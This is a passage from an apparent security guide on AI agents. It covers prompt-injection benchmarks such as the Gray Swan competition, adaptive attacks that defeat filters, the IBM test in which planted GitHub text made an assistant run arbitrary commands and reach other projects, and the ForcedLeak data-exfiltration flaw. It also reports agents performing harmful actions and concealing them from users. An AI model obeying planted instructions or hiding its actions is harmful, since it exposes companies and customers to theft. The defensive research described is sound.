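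ASD's ACSC and its partners also combine zero trust with control over the agent. They recommend a central policy decision for each request and refer readers to NIST's architecture. They also want companies to keep a registry of approved agents, refuse any agent or key not in it, and require cryptographic proof that each agent is running unmodified code. A company can impose all this on agents it deploys itself. But an agent in an employee's session presents the employee's valid credentials, so the company has no unknown agent key to refuse.

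Zero trust therefore reduces how much the company has to control, but the company must still be able to place checks at the resource and in the identity system that neither the agent nor the user can avoid. For an agent on a personal laptop, these may be the only places where such checks are possible.

### What official guidance covers and leaves out

NIST has not yet published the detailed controls it plans for agents. It plans to release them as overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. The project began in 2025 as overlays for "AI systems". NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* on 20 October 2026 to follow an executive order on terminology. The project page lists five proposed uses, including single agents and multi-agent systems, but has no draft overlay for either. None of the five is specifically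 about software that employees install without approval. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline from January, puts the volume on agents last in the planned release order. NIST then expected to finish the whole series in 2027.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), an open community of security specialists, released its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work and with input from over 100 contributors. The project presents the list as a starting point for "builders, defenders, and decision-makers". The list covers risks and mitigations for agents in general, so a company still has to work out whether it controls the place where each mitigation would operate.

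ASD's ACSC and its partners published their guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It is the broadest of the national documents, covering design, development, deployment and operation, and it recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It does not discuss agents that employees install themselves or devices that the organisation does not manage. The NCSC's interim advice of August has a similar audience, which the accountancy institute ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes as system designers and operators. The NCSC said that formal guidance was still in development and would eventually replace the interim advice.

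In a separate blog post on 7 September 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce the use of unapproved AI tools rather than try to eliminate it, because they cannot hope to block every tool (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*). It recommended open discussion with staff about the tools they want and clear rules for using AI securely. This may well reduce the number of unapproved agents, but it puts no enforcement point between an agent and the company's data. In its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), NCSC Ireland similarly tells public bodies to set policies that include AI tools already in informal use.

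In March 2026, China's national computer emergency response centre and an industry association published guidance on OpenClaw, an agent that people install themselves. They told ordinary users to install it on a dedicated device, a virtual machine or a container instead of an everyday work computer, and to avoid running it with administrator privileges or giving it private data, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The emergency response centre separately advised authorities, state-owned companies and banks not to install OpenClaw on work devices, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.

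Running an agent on a dedicated device keeps it away from the files and saved passwords on a work laptop. But the user sets up this isolation and can undo it, so an employer cannot count it as an enforced control. The isolation also does not limit which accounts the user connects. If an employee signs in to a work mailbox on the dedicated device, the agent can read the same mail it could read on the work laptop.

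## Measuring how well models and filters resist planted instructions

A model's resistance to planted instructions comes from its training, so it still applies when an employee installs an agent on an unmanaged machine. The only other safeguards that come with the agent are any filters the model provider runs on its own servers. But the employee chooses the model, and models differ widely in how well they resist.

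The company chooses the model for customer-facing agents and shared internal platforms, and can add its own filters. In all three deployments, resistance to planted instructions makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't change what the agent can access or do.

### How developers train resistance

Developers use two main methods, often together. OpenAI researchers published the first, the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. It ranks the text a model receives by source, with the deploying company's instructions first, the user's requests second, and documents and tool outputs last. The developer trains the model on examples where text of different ranks conflicts, and rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked text. The training also needs examples without a conflict, or the model would learn to ignore useful content such as an invoice's due date.

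The second method is adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks and trains the model to withstand them. Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated system to write planted instructions that targeted sensitive information, then trained its Gemini model to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

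*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on image recognition in which models trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Training gave meaningful protection only when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### How filters work

A filter is a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model. An input filter examines an email, web page or tool output before the model receives it. An output filter examines the model's answer, or the action it has requested, before either takes effect. A company can run both on its own servers.

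Many input filters are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. They score each text and block any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless text.

Some planted instructions look like ordinary business messages. A note on an invoice saying the supplier has changed banks could come from the supplier or from a thief, and the wording may be identical. A text filter cannot tell them apart, because someone has to check the new account with the supplier.

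Google trains the detection models for its Workspace office software on synthetic variations of known attacks. It combines these models with fixed rules, such as cleaning up web links and asking the user to confirm certain actions. The rules can limit the damage even when a model misses an attack.

### The Gray Swan competition

The most detailed public comparison of models comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. An attempt went as follows:

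1. The participant picked a scenario and a model whose name the organisers had hidden. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails.
2. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of a marketing email or a comment in a code file. The participant could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. In the email scenario, it was to mark a message about a contract deadline as read.
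3. The agent took one turn, in which it could use several tools.
4. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer hid this from the user. Most scenarios required both.

In all, 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%), followed by two other Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). The rate was 4.8% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of any model.

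The competition covered three kinds of agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that call tools for tasks such as shopping or banking, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% on coding agents. Coding agents may not be inherently safer, because Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real sessions, and suggest that these may resemble what the models saw in safety training. These rates are averages, and individual models differed widely. When the agent operated a screen, attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% on Opus 4.5.

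A buyer cannot infer a model's resistance to planted instructions from its general ability. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the relationship between test score and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the agent's tools. They had also asked vendors to turn off their filters. But the rates count only attacks that the agent's answer didn't reveal, so they understate how often agents carried out the harmful action. If an agent sends a company's money to a thief, mentioning the payment afterwards makes little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice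 its published rate, and in nearly half of those cases its answer revealed some sign of the attack.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models did best. However, Gray Swan ran it and wrote the report, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. All 13 models date from 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan has also opened a public contest to attack agents in the harnesses that customers use, which is a more realistic test than one with simulated tools.

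### Attacks tailored to the defence

An earlier study found that many published defences had looked strong because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. A program proposes a text, scores the result, keeps the most promising versions and revises them. The defences in the table target planted instructions, but some of the others target harmful requests by users.

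| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

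Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human participants together succeeded in all of them.

These percentages are not comparable with those from the Gray Swan competition, where a rate is the share of single attempts that worked. An adaptive search can try the same case many times and counts as successful if it ends with a working attack. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and gave the search each filter's confidence score, which a company would normally keep private. The study therefore shows what a determined attacker could achieve, not how often an ordinary malicious email would work. Nasr and colleagues still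 consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

### Results in the 2026 system cards

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, a report on its tests and risks. Results published since mid-2026 show large improvements. The figures below for Anthropic's Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models come from TechRepublic.

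| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% (5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Indirect attacks | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Indirect attacks | 2.94% |

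Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Fable 5.1 is the same model with stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests, indirect attacks on Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones, which suggests that planted text is a greater danger than an attack typed by the user. The two tests used different attacks, however, so the true ratio may differ.

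Google explains how it tests its models but gives buyers less to compare. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests Gemini with adaptive attacks. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker does not know the conversation, so one planted text has to work across many conversations. But the Gemini 3 system card gives no attack success rate, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, which found none in Meta's card either.

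When developers publish rates, they may use different units. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts, or about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent. OpenAI has also published resistance as a score in which higher is better. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, this small-looking drop means that successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about 18 times as many.

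### Why a low rate per attempt is not a low risk

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time overall in the competition. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%. The table extends the calculation to more attempts and to two other published rates.

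| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks) | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 138 attempts. A thousand attempts would produce five successes on average. If a refund agent can pay at most £100 at a time, those five would cost the retailer at most £500. Without that cap, they could cost far more.

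A result of zero needs the same care. If 129 independent trials produce no success, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at a 95% confidence level. For the 720 failed attempts that Trajectory Labs made on Anthropic's newest models, the corresponding limit is 0.4%. The actual rate may be far lower, but at 0.4% an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

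**Attempts are not independent.** Some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and a text that has failed once is likely to fail again. Participants in the competition beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Suppose that attempts were spread evenly across all 37 scenarios and successes evenly across those 13. The overall attack success rate of 0.5% would then correspond to about 1.4% in each of the 13 and zero elsewhere. An attacker who chose a scenario at random and made 1,000 attempts would have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with the formula's 99.3%.

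Another Gray Swan benchmark shows the same effect. Its very strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

But attackers can reuse what works, and an attack that has worked once is far more likely to succeed than an average attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that companies also need protection in the system around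 the model, such as designs that keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions.

**The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on the deployment.** Anyone can send messages to a public refund agent and see the replies immediately. At one message a minute, 1,000 attempts take less than 17 hours. The company can limit messages per customer and suspend accounts that keep triggering a filter, although an attacker may open new accounts.

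An outsider who targets an internal assistant has to send an email or plant a document and wait for the assistant to process it, and often never learns the result. A thousand suspicious emails to one employee would probably attract attention. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of employees at different companies, and needs only one of their agents to follow the instruction in it.

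The attacker can also practise elsewhere, because most of these models are available to any paying customer and anyone can install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw. An attacker can make thousands of attempts on a private copy and send only the text that worked, so the company's logs would contain a single attempt. The text may still fail, because the attacker doesn't know the company's instructions or the employee's conversation. A test like Google's is therefore a better guide to such an attack than one in which the attacker sees the whole conversation.

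### What to ask a supplier

A supplier that offers a success rate for attacks on its model, agent or filter should also be able to answer these questions.

1. **Which version did the supplier test, and were the filters on?** Models change quickly. Anthropic had already replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 by 11 November 2026, when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the new system card. Filters can also account for much of a result, and a buyer who runs the model in another harness may not get them.
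2. **How many attempts did the attackers have?** The buyer should ask for the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts on the same task, along with the computing time or working hours that the attackers could spend. A rate averaged over all attempts may hide a few tasks that are easy to attack.
3. **Were the attacks fixed or adaptive?** The supplier should say whether the attackers knew how the defence worked, whether they could revise failed attacks and whether skilled people took part. A low rate against a published list of old attacks says little about new ones.
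4. **What tools did the agent have?** Results for the same model can vary enormously. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, as VentureBeat reported from its system card of February 2026. When it operated a graphical screen, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A buyer planning a browser agent should ignore the coding result.
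5. **What counted as a success?** Some tests count every harmful action, while others count only those that the agent concealed. The first measure is more relevant to an agent that can move money or delete records.
6. **How often does the filter block harmless text?** Nasr and colleagues found that the filters they tested already had more false alarms than other defences, and could not catch subtler attacks without adding many more.

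Even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. Suppose a company's agents process 10,000 documents a day, one of which contains a planted instruction. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless documents would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 110 would be real. A higher threshold might reduce the false alarms to ten a day, but the filter would probably miss more attacks. The supplier should therefore give the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold, preferably measured on a sample of the buyer's own documents.

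## Securing agents that serve customers and the public

Anyone can send a customer-facing agent one attack after another, so even a model that resists almost all of them will probably fail eventually. But the company knows in advance what the agent is for, and it controls the harness, the tools, the accounts and usually the servers. This means it can check every action before the agent takes it.

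A fixed task makes such checks practical. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They are more hopeful about agents built for one application. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. This is easier to enforce for an agent that only handles orders and returns, because its permitted actions make a short list, while nobody can list every harmful action open to an assistant that does whatever staff ask.

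*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives an idea of how much work it takes to turn written service policies into rules that a program checks before each tool call. The policies of a simulated retailer, airline and telecoms company became 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of code. An automated tool drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of each policy that a tool can enforce. An instruction such as "do not give legal advice" would still depend on the model following it.

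### Building the agent in six steps

1. **Write the task as a closed list of actions.** A retailer might allow six: look up an order, track a delivery, start a return, refund a returned item, answer from the handbook, and hand over to a person. The harness rejects anything else. A command line or a free-form database query doesn't belong on the list, because a single tool of that kind allows countless different actions.

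2. **Tie each session to a verified customer, outside the model.** The customer signs in on the website, and the server attaches the customer's number to every tool call. The model never supplies that number, so no story told in the chat can change it. An order number is not proof of identity, since it also appears on parcels and in forwarded emails. Visitors who haven't signed in get public information only.

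3. **Make each tool check ownership and amount itself.** The refund tool should look up who placed the order and what they paid. It should not accept either fact from the model.

4. **Cap value and rate.** The retailer needs limits per refund, per order, per customer and per day. With only a limit per refund, a customer could claim a large sum in several small parts.

5. **Treat the agent's output as untrusted.** As with Copilot Cowork, a link or image in a reply can carry data to an outside server. The website should therefore show replies as plain text and allow links only to pages the company has approved.

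6. **Hand over to a person under fixed conditions.** These might be a refund above the cap, a new payment destination or a customer who asks for a human. The model may suggest a handover too, but the conditions must work even if it doesn't.

The second step often goes wrong when the agent uses one powerful account for all customers. *AI Agents in the Enterprise*, a white paper from the identity software vendor Okta, describes an agent that serves hundreds of people at once and shows one customer another customer's order history. Okta recommends filtering the records before they enter the agent's context, so that the model never receives data the customer shouldn't see.

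In the sixth step, the company must carry out exactly the action the person approved. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) does this with a separate program, the only one that can perform external actions. The program ties each approval to the exact request, including the recipient, the customer's session and the version of any document involved. It rejects the request if the agent changes the recipient after approval, and it accepts each approval only once.

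### Why the tools need their own checks

Many companies write their refund policy into the agent's instructions and give it tools that carry out any correctly formatted request. If the model misapplies the policy, the tool still carries out the request and reports no error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this problem with simulated airline customers. In 78% of the failures by an agent built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error, and the conversation would have looked normal to a manager reading it.

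Reddy and colleagues then added four fixed checks between the agent and the tools. One of them reads the fare type, the insurance and the flight status before it allows a cancellation. If the rules forbid the cancellation, the check blocks it and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with 750 runs. The newer GPT-5.2 also attempted forbidden changes, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% over the same number of runs, although they did not repeat that test.

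The checks varied in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly, but only 5% of another check's blocks were correct. A company should therefore review what each check blocks, or it may turn away honest customers without noticing. The checks also helped little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the rules, which supports building the rules into the tools from the start.

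In this experiment, a request went through if a check crashed. That prevents a software fault from stopping legitimate work, but a refund tool should refuse the request instead. Checks of this kind add almost no delay. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median of 0.72 milliseconds per decision with 32 agents running at once.

### A refund request from start to finish

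The imaginary retailer's refund agent can refund up to £100 at a time and halts when it reaches 50 refunds in an hour or 100 in a day. A customer who has already returned a £64 lamp writes that it arrived broken and asks for a refund.

| Step | What happens | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | The website opens a session | The server confirms who the customer is | The agent gives public information only |
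| Choice of action | The model requests a refund for the lamp | The harness confirms that the action is on the list | The harness discards the request |
| Ownership | The refund tool looks up the order | The order belongs to the signed-in customer | The tool answers "order not found" |
| Eligibility | The tool reads the order and the warehouse record | The warehouse has the lamp, and the retailer has not refunded it before | The tool offers a return label or explains the refusal |
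| Amount and destination | The tool reads the price and the original card | The payment system accepts only these values | The request goes to a person |
| Limits | The payment system counts recent refunds | The refund is within £100 and below both halts | The payment waits for a person |
| Reply | The harness fills in a fixed confirmation | The website allows only approved links | The website removes the link |

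If the customer insists that the lamp cost £640, the payment is still £64, because the tool takes the price from the order. If the customer gives someone else's order number, the tool returns the same response as for a number that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't use the agent to find out which order numbers are real.

The model can still make mistakes within these limits. It might choose the wrong item from the customer's own order, but the refund would fail unless the warehouse had received that item too. It might also refuse a valid claim, which costs the retailer nothing directly but is unfair to the customer, who needs an easy way to reach a person.

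A badly built tool can issue the same refund twice if two conversations request it at the same moment and both check for an earlier refund before either records one. To prevent this, the tool has to reserve the refund in the order record before it sends any money, and the database must allow only one such reservation.

None of these checks detects a customer who returns a box with a brick in it. The warehouse has to inspect the contents, as it would if a human agent had approved the refund.

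### Designs that stop untrusted text from choosing actions

The checks above limit what the agent can do after the model has chosen an action. A developer can also limit how much untrusted text influences that choice.

**Selecting from fixed actions** is the simplest design. The model uses a customer's message to choose one action from a fixed list, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes to the customer without passing through the model again, so text hidden in an order record or a product review can't affect the next action. The customer can still influence which action the model chooses, so every action on the list has to be safe for that customer to request. The agent can't handle requests that its developers did not foresee.

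When the model has to put the result into words, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest removing the customer's original message first. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The agent turns the request into a database query, and the harness deletes the message. The model then writes the quote from the query and its result, without seeing the instruction.

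**Planning before reading** lets an agent take several steps. The model fixes the sequence of tool calls after it sees the user's request but before it sees any outside material. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the manager. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the words of the email.

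**CaMeL**, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further by tracking where each piece of data came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants. With CaMeL, a single agent would handle it like this:

1. A planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the applicants' data. It writes a short program: read the database, summarise the result, send the summary to Julie.
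2. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source.
3. A second model, which has no tools, writes the summary. An instruction hidden in an application may distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the program.
4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. The policy might forbid sending applicants' data to anyone outside the personnel department.

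The guarantee covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent passed a summary containing planted text to a messaging agent. The summary became part of the messaging agent's instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added an email to an outsider. The remedy was to send instructions and data through separate channels. Passing only an order number from the refund agent to the staff assistant follows the same principle.

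A bigger limitation for public agents is that CaMeL and planning before reading both treat the user's request as trusted. They protect an honest customer from a malicious web page, but not the company from a dishonest customer, whose message determines the plan. The closed list and the checks inside the tools have to provide that protection.

### What the designs cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 survey, reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in task performance in systems of several agents. The table shows how many of 112 professional tasks each model completed with CaMeL in every agent and without it. The tasks include choosing the sensors that would reveal an overheating cooling unit.

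| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | −21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | −5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | −16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | −20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | −43.8 |

Each rate has a margin of error of six to nine points, so the small loss for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance. On a second set of 97 tasks with email, banking, messaging and travel tools, the same model's rate fell from 86.6% to 73.2%, and GPT-4.1's fell from 78.4% to 38.1%. In return, the average success rate of planted instructions in that set fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and to zero with the separate channels. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

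Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL required the agent to commit to a plan before seeing the data. An agent without CaMeL can notice that a record is missing and look elsewhere, but a CaMeL program can only do what the planning model anticipated when writing it. In other cases, one agent returned data for a neighbouring date or machine, and the program continued as if the data were correct. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen.

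These losses should matter less for a fixed task. A refund follows nearly the same steps every time, so a developer can write the program once, including what to do when a record is missing, and test it before launch. The model then only has to recognise that the customer wants a refund. No published measurement compares the designs on a task this narrow, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend that a customer service chatbot select from fixed actions and remove the customer's message before the model writes the reply.

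Planning before reading suits a fixed task that involves outside documents, such as a warranty claim with a repair shop's report attached. CaMeL is more useful when requests vary too much for a developer to write the plans in advance. An agent that handles such varied requests is closer to a general assistant, and a company should ask whether it needs to offer one to the public.

Ma and Schmid tested a different compromise, in which the agent receives short summaries and reference numbers instead of the protected data. With GPT-4o-mini, the completion rate for ordinary AgentDojo tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.64%. An agent that tells customers about their parcels could work similarly, because it rarely needs to see a full address or card number.

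### IBM's test of a public software assistant

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a public agent has a general tool instead of a closed list. It describes two tests that the IBM Research team ran on proprietary agents in 2025. The first was on a GitHub assistant that proposed fixes for software problems. When a project's owner attached a special tag to a problem report, the assistant read the report and the project's code, then proposed a fix.

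Eykholt and colleagues considered two attackers: a project owner who misused the assistant, and an outsider who could read the code and file a problem report but couldn't change anything. The outsider had to hide instructions in a report and wait for an honest owner to tag it. The testers had the assistant's source code, which sped up their work, but they judged that a determined attacker could have learned much the same by using the assistant.

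The developers had relied on three safeguards, and all of them failed.

The assistant could run only command-line commands on an approved list, and a filter checked for dangerous options. Some of the approved commands had little-known functions that could start any other program. The filter compared text with fixed patterns, so it recognised a command's name but not everything the command could do. A list of approved commands therefore doesn't limit an agent to a fixed set of actions, because a command that can start other programs may do almost anything, unlike a single action such as reading a particular file.

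The developers regarded the owner's tag as consent to everything the assistant did next. But the owner had approved the report without being able to see everything in it. GitHub showed the owner a formatted page, while the assistant received the underlying text, which could include instructions that the page did not display.

The company's existing security monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside addresses. The assistant's actions came from a trusted internal service, so the monitoring raised no alarm.

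Once the testers could run their own programs, they opened a connection from the assistant's container to an outside server. The container was not properly isolated and could reach internal resources, including a cloud store that held copies of other projects registered with the assistant. A stranger who could only file a problem report in one project could therefore have reached the code of others. The testers worked in a separate copy of the system, so they put no customers at risk, and they reported their findings to the developers.

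The assistant also made attacks easier to develop. It posted detailed comments even when an attempt failed, and anyone could practise on their own project before attacking a more valuable one. A public agent should give the customer a short, fixed refusal and record the details only in the company's log.

An assistant that only proposes repairs needs tools to read files and write a suggestion, but not a command line. If the assistant had been limited to those tools, the hidden instructions could still have produced a bad repair that a developer might have accepted, but they would not have given a stranger control of the server.

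### ForcedLeak: when a public form feeds an internal agent

An agent can be open to the public even if no customer chats with it. Salesforce, which sells customer relationship software, offers a form that companies can put on their websites to collect enquiries. The enquiries go into the same database as other customer records, where Salesforce's Agentforce agents can process them. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported a flaw, which it called ForcedLeak, in this arrangement. The Hacker News (2025) gave its severity as 9.4 out of 10 on a standard scale.

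An outsider could put instructions into the form, and an agent processing the enquiry could then collect other customers' data and send it out. Salesforce had a list of trusted web addresses, but the registration of one domain on the list had expired, so an attacker could have taken over that domain. Salesforce recovered the domain and began to enforce the list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

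Verifying the customer in each session, the second safeguard for a public agent, would not have helped here, because the form was open to strangers by design and the agent served the company's own staff. The company needed to treat every form field as untrusted for as long as the database kept it. An agent that sorts enquiries could read one enquiry and choose a category and a salesperson without access to other customers' records.

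The company should also maintain its list of permitted addresses by giving each entry an owner, a reason and a review date, and by removing domains that nobody uses. A newer Salesforce product has a safer default. According to *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*, the agent removes web addresses from its output unless an administrator has listed them as trusted.

### Who answers for what the agent says

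A customer-facing agent can cause a loss just by giving wrong information, even if it uses no tools. The best-known ruling on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

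The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without reasonable care to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the customer had no reason to trust one page of it more than another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

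The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal heard little about how the chatbot worked. But California lawmakers have since taken a similar approach. AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

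The need for reasonable reliance also limits what a manipulative customer can gain. In 2023 a user got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a car for one dollar. Such a user would struggle to show reasonable reliance on the offer, unlike Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question and got a plausible answer. The dealer still suffered embarrassing publicity, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count among the main risks of a public chatbot.

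A company can reduce its legal exposure by having the agent quote dated, approved text when it answers questions about prices, deadlines or refund rights. The model can find the right passage but should not rewrite it. A disclaimer that the agent may be wrong is a poor substitute, because Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot linked to the correct policy. The company should also store the exact words each customer saw and the version of the policy then in force, so it can show what the agent promised.

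### Acceptance tests before launch

Showing that an agent refuses a fraudulent refund proves little, because it may also refuse honest customers or give in after repeated attempts. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better model for a test. It simulates persistent customers of a retailer who do not know its internal policy and who change their approach when the agent resists. Each forbidden request has at least one permitted counterpart. For example, the agent must refuse to send a refund as a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval, but it may put the refund on a gift card already on the customer's account.

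The agent passes an attack only if it uses no forbidden tool and the database ends in the state that the permitted actions would have produced. An agent that refuses everything therefore fails whenever the customer ends up accepting a permitted solution. The combined score gives credit for a refusal in proportion to the share of matching honest requests the agent completes. If the agent refuses the fraud but completes only one of two honest requests, it earns half the credit.

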